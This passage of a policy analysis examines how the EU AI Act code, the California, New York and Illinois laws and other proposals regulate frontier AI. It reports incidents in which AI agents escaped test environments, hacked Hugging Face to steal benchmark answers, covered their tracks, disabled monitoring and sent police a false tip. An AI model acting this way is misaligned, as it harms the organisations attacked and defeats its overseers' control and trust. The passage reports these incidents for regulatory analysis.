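xAI signed on 31 July 2025 and published its overdue Seoul safety framework in August, the month the legal duties began. The timing suggests that the law moved xAI where a voluntary promise had not, though the company may have been about to publish anyway.

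Meta rejected the entire code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, including its testing requirements, but without the legal certainty that the code gives signatories.

### Testing before release

The Future of Life Institute hosts the text of the safety chapter with a statement by the experts who chaired its drafting (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). A signatory with a systemic-risk model agrees to the following steps:

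1. It writes a framework that sets tiers of risk, explains which risks it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards that each tier requires. It must finish this at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.
2. It runs lighter tests throughout development at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.
3. It carries out a full assessment before release. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
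4. It sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the risks it found, how it analysed them and what it did about them.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. In Seoul, companies promised to monitor how close a model was to a threshold, but they did not promise to forecast when they would cross it. The forecasts required by the Code could give the AI Office time to prepare before a dangerous model exists.

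Signatories can revise their frameworks if they record what they changed and why. The Seoul commitments had a similar clause, but under the code the new version must also remain "at least state-of-the-art". A company that weakened its framework might therefore have to justify the change to a regulator as well as to its critics.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, whereas the Paris Call asks for them only "where appropriate". According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can do without them if it shows either that the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been through the code's process or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

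Both exceptions could end up covering many models. One relies on a comparison with an earlier model, which depends partly on benchmark scores. Two models could both score near the maximum, as on some of the tests OpenAI retired for GPT-6 Astra, and still differ in how dangerous they are. The other exception applies when a company can't find an available evaluator, which might honestly happen because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

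The European Commission's AI Office has tried to define what counts as a proper outside evaluation. It held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission has also sent companies guidance on how such evaluations should work. She stresses that evaluators need enough time as well as expertise.

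### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives the framework, the model reports and the incident reports, and must keep confidential information secret. The public gets much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. The code is therefore stricter than the White House commitments about what companies tell the government, but in some cases it requires them to disclose less to the public.

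Outsiders can check little about incident reporting. The code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Commission has published a reporting template, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But neither the company nor the Commission has to announce that a report exists or when it arrived.

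In spring 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report about the hijacking. Eleven days later Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI sent a document that the Commission did not count as a formal report, but the public cannot see the file. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had informed the Commission, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the deadline.

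Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed a report about the attack on Hugging Face but none about another incident in May. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Act does not clearly specify how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

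Nobody appears to have scored signatories' compliance with the code as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. Such a study would be difficult because the most useful evidence is in the AI Office's confidential files. Company insiders can send evidence to the AI Office through an anonymous whistleblower tool. The public has a separate complaints tool, but according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), it does not cover the duties for general-purpose models. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel.

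### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's main powers over model developers.

| Article of the Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
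| 101 | Impose fines |

The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power, which is why Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds talks in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding, so a voluntary promise could become enforceable.

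The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and Virkkunen said it went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to about 20 companies according to Virkkunen, or more than 30 according to Mondaq.

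Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The first serious test of the law then involved OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission was looking into the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had believed that the test environments were isolated, but they had live internet access. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office had found the documents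 insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests partly concerned whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though it might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had obtained information that companies had not volunteered, but it had announced no fine or recall under these rules. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

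### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply because both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament consider this a gap that leaves Europeans "unprotected". They include Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

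The Commission rejects that reading. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If courts accept this, companies will be answerable for escapes. But the Commission could still struggle to act against a badly sealed test environment before a model escapes, when action would be most useful.

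As an alternative, Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports this approach because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The companies' best reply is that the code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act's reach, so whatever the code adds about testing is voluntary.

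The same uncertainty affects incident reports. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents.

### Too weak or too burdensome

Defenders of the code can say that it turned the industry's better practices into legal expectations. Leading developers already had safety frameworks, risk thresholds and red teams, and the code made these part of a recognised way to obey the law. Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" when urging companies to sign (IAPP). This probably helps explain why most leading American developers accepted it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter could influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

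The Code also keeps the weaknesses of the existing practice it builds on. Each company still decides which risks are acceptable and chooses its own outside evaluators. SaferAI's review found that a framework combining the best features of every company's would earn barely half marks, so "state-of-the-art" may not be a high standard. The AI Office can challenge a company's choices, which is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, but it needs experts who can recognise a poor risk assessment written by a company with far more staff.

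Those experts are scarce. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Before enforcement began, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. In October, The New Indian Express put the total at around 125. The chairs pointed out that by paying more and hiring faster, UK AISI had recruited leading researchers from AI companies even though it had no regulations to enforce.

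Meta and the US government make the opposite complaint, that the EU asks too much. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, which suggests that large developers can bear the cost. Smaller companies have a better case. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, which would impose duties meant for the most advanced developers on companies well behind them. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or to consider a model's abilities as well as its training compute. Either change would also let the AI Office concentrate its few specialists on the most dangerous models.

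The Commission also depends on governments outside the EU. President Trump has accused it of using technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen that dispute. American export controls can keep a model from European testers regardless of the Act's provisions on access. After the June 2026 controls, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again.

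## US state laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring some of what AI developers first promised voluntarily. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois will not require frameworks or audits until 2028. The EU's AI Act goes further than all three state laws by allowing a regulator to test a model or order a company to withdraw it.

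### What the laws take from voluntary practice

The laws apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights, and risks from models that only its own staff use. In the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but finds their reporting too uneven to protect the public. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its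 risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card, so a company that had kept its Seoul commitments had little new to write.

None of the laws requires red teaming. A company must explain how it assesses dangerous abilities, but it chooses the tests and thresholds itself. If it promises in its framework to red-team before each release, it must do so, because breaking its own framework is a violation, while a rival that lists only automated benchmarks has no such duty. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and the laws set no minimum standard to prevent it.

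A company can also weaken a framework it has already published, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which roughly matches the Seoul commitments.

### What the laws add

The main additions are deadlines, penalties and, in Illinois, an auditor.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
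| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this act | Yes |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Few of the voluntary pledges gave governments regular information about unreleased models.

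The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A state attorney general enforcing SB 53 does not have to show that a broken promise mattered to consumers, as the Federal Trade Commission would. But the penalties are small compared with the EU's, which rise with a company's turnover. They also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but does not face these fines if it fails to.

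California's legislature considered a stronger law. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The delay was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Amendments listed by the California Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal models confidential.

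New York and Illinois have a requirement that superficially resembles a licence. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the programme's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not test results. A state official could not reject it on the grounds that a model seemed dangerous.

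### Illinois's auditors

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed law, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

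In the bill text published before the governor signed it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The audit covers only whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and the state of its internal controls. An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully followed weak procedures, as Responsible Care's auditors could in the chemical industry. But Illinois's auditors must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements, so readers may learn more from their reports than from a certificate.

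### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company cannot punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

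The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 probably held jobs of this kind. But their dispute concerned communication with outside safety groups, which are not on SB 53's list of recipients. Their warnings to managers might qualify if they had reason to believe the danger was catastrophic or that OpenAI had broken the law.

### The record under SB 53

Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first summary, which will combine and anonymise the reports, is due in January 2027 at the earliest. No fine under SB 53 appears to be public.

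The most detailed public allegation comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of a Fortune report, describes the dispute. OpenAI committed in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to rating each new model from one to three in four areas (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), with the ratings determining which safeguards apply. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

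OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as its main safety policy. That defence is plausible for cyberattacks, since OpenAI published a detailed assessment of Astra's abilities. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no separate assessment of that risk. OpenAI may have made the ratings without publishing them, but SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results of assessments under the framework.

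No study appears to have compared companies' disclosures before and after SB 53. Such a study would have to separate the effect of SB 53 from that of the EU's rules, which became enforceable in the same year. It would also need to check whether companies followed their frameworks, because a longer system card could still omit the most important assessment.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the reporting rules

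The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how the reporting duty works in a difficult case. Much of the following chronology comes from International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Investigators later recover about 17,600 actions by the agents from this period, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems |
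| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a fuller account |
| September | California opens an investigation and subpoenas OpenAI |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that the platform might hold the answers and tried to steal them instead of solving the problems. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests.

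SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
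- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The first three definitions do not seem to fit, since no account of the attack reports deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. The fourth might fit, because the agents tried to cover their tracks. The exception for tests probably does not apply, since ExploitGym tested hacking, not deceiving OpenAI. California would still have to show that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would help the state's case.

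A later discovery may fit the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the agents were in internal use, OpenAI could less easily invoke the exception for tests. The legal question would be whether the agents had used deception that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

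Even if the Hugging Face attack qualified as a reportable incident, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI reported it to California on time. OpenAI announced the attack in a blog post within 15 days of the first recorded action, but that does not count as a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither the White House commitments nor the Frontier Model Forum's agreement set a reporting deadline, and OpenAI's report to the EU is also confidential.

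California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI proposed a partial remedy on 22 August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security.

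### The Australian and Philadelphia incidents

An OpenAI agent also infiltrated an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The American press had reported the incident by late September. On 10 November the Australian government released a review's recommendations and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

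SB 53 would probably not have helped Australia. Unauthorised access to a health website counts as a critical safety incident only if it meets one of the law's four definitions. If OpenAI had filed a report, California could have passed it to the US federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's law is more flexible, since it lets the state share reports with "other governmental entities".

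Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes a less serious example of the same problem. In July, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported that the police considered the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". SB 53 probably required no report, because the model had misled the police rather than its developer and nobody was hurt. The police still had good reason to want one, since a false lead in a murder case can waste investigators' time without injuring anyone.

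### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so LASST relied on California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court to bar the agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission and to require safer development practices.

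OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST's most obvious difficulty is that the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST says the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH. A court could find that harm too indirect to support the suit without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault.

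Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safety measures, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Such an order would go further than any of the three state laws, because the third party could hold up development.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The suit reportedly relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, not on SB 53. One advantage of these older laws is that the state does not have to show that the attack fits one of SB 53's four definitions.

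The complaint also suggests that voluntary disclosure had left out many incidents. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. These were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

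OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified. Even if that is true, it would not by itself excuse weak safeguards at OpenAI.

The state is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be at most $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. The more important demands are for a court order changing how OpenAI works and for the profits from practices the state considers unlawful.

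### Proposals in Congress and Australia

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill grew out of a draft published in June, so the attack cannot have inspired most of it, but it gave Congress a concrete reason to consider the bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including model cards, audits and incident reports.

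The bill would give the federal government two powers that the state laws do not provide. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess developers, and that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

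The bill might also cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack more clearly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable. But the draft omitted the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers. A definition that included this category and did not require harm would cover both an escape that hurt nobody and a model that secretly disabled its monitors.

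Two other bills are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their most advanced systems. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to find, track and control AI agents.

Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate its own rules for frontier developers operating in the country. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, quickly report incidents to the government, and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has not yet defined "frontier company" or "reportable incident", or set the size of the penalties.

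| | Who examines the company or model | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | The company, with outside evaluators if its framework calls for them | No official under these laws |
| Illinois law | An auditor chosen by the company | No official under this law |
| FRONTIER Act | Federally licensed private organisations | The commerce secretary, in an imminent emergency |
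| AI Kill Switch Act | Not its main subject | The company, which must have a way to shut its system down |
| Australian plan | Independent evaluators, on terms still to be settled | Not yet specified |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving the commerce secretary a veto over model releases, but it would not require routine approval before each one. To block a release, the secretary would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which is hard to get unless the licensed assessors see the model early enough.

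Australia must also decide how far to protect companies that disclose their mistakes. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on using voluntarily disclosed information against a company in enforcement, and the government has accepted a review's recommendation to explore similar protection. This could encourage companies to give early warning of near misses. But if the protection also covered reports that the law already required, a company might avoid punishment for a mistake just by reporting it.

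### The case against binding rules

The most common objection to state laws is that there are many different ones. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Reporting deadlines, for example, differ between states, so a company that prepared for California's 15-day deadline must now be ready to report within three days.

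These three laws are fairly uniform, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they effectively create a national standard. The objection to a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if one state prohibited something that another required, but a company can generally satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each rule. The states can also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, though Illinois will do so only if those rules include independent audits.

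Cost is a weaker argument against these laws than against the EU's. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already write frameworks and system cards. Audits will add to the expense, and qualified auditors may be scarce. Costs could rise further if Illinois's auditors, the White House accord's auditors and the EU's outside evaluators all asked for different evidence about the same model.

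Rules can also become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". The state laws partly avoid this problem by letting companies choose their tests, and California must review its main definitions every year. The Hugging Face attack still supports Freedman's point, because SB 53 was less than a year old when hundreds of agents attacked another company, and the law did not clearly make that a reportable event.

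A federal law could settle the conflicts between states, but it could also remove existing protections. According to Saxena, the office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's co-sponsor, said the FRONTIER Act would federalise the safety laws of all three states. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but generally let states regulate how people use AI. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

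The effect of a federal replacement for SB 53 would depend largely on who enforced it. A commerce secretary could act against a developer anywhere in the country, but if the secretary chose not to, California could no longer use SB 53 to act itself. A compromise would set a federal minimum and let state attorneys general enforce it too, so that companies had one set of rules and enforcement didn't depend on a single official.
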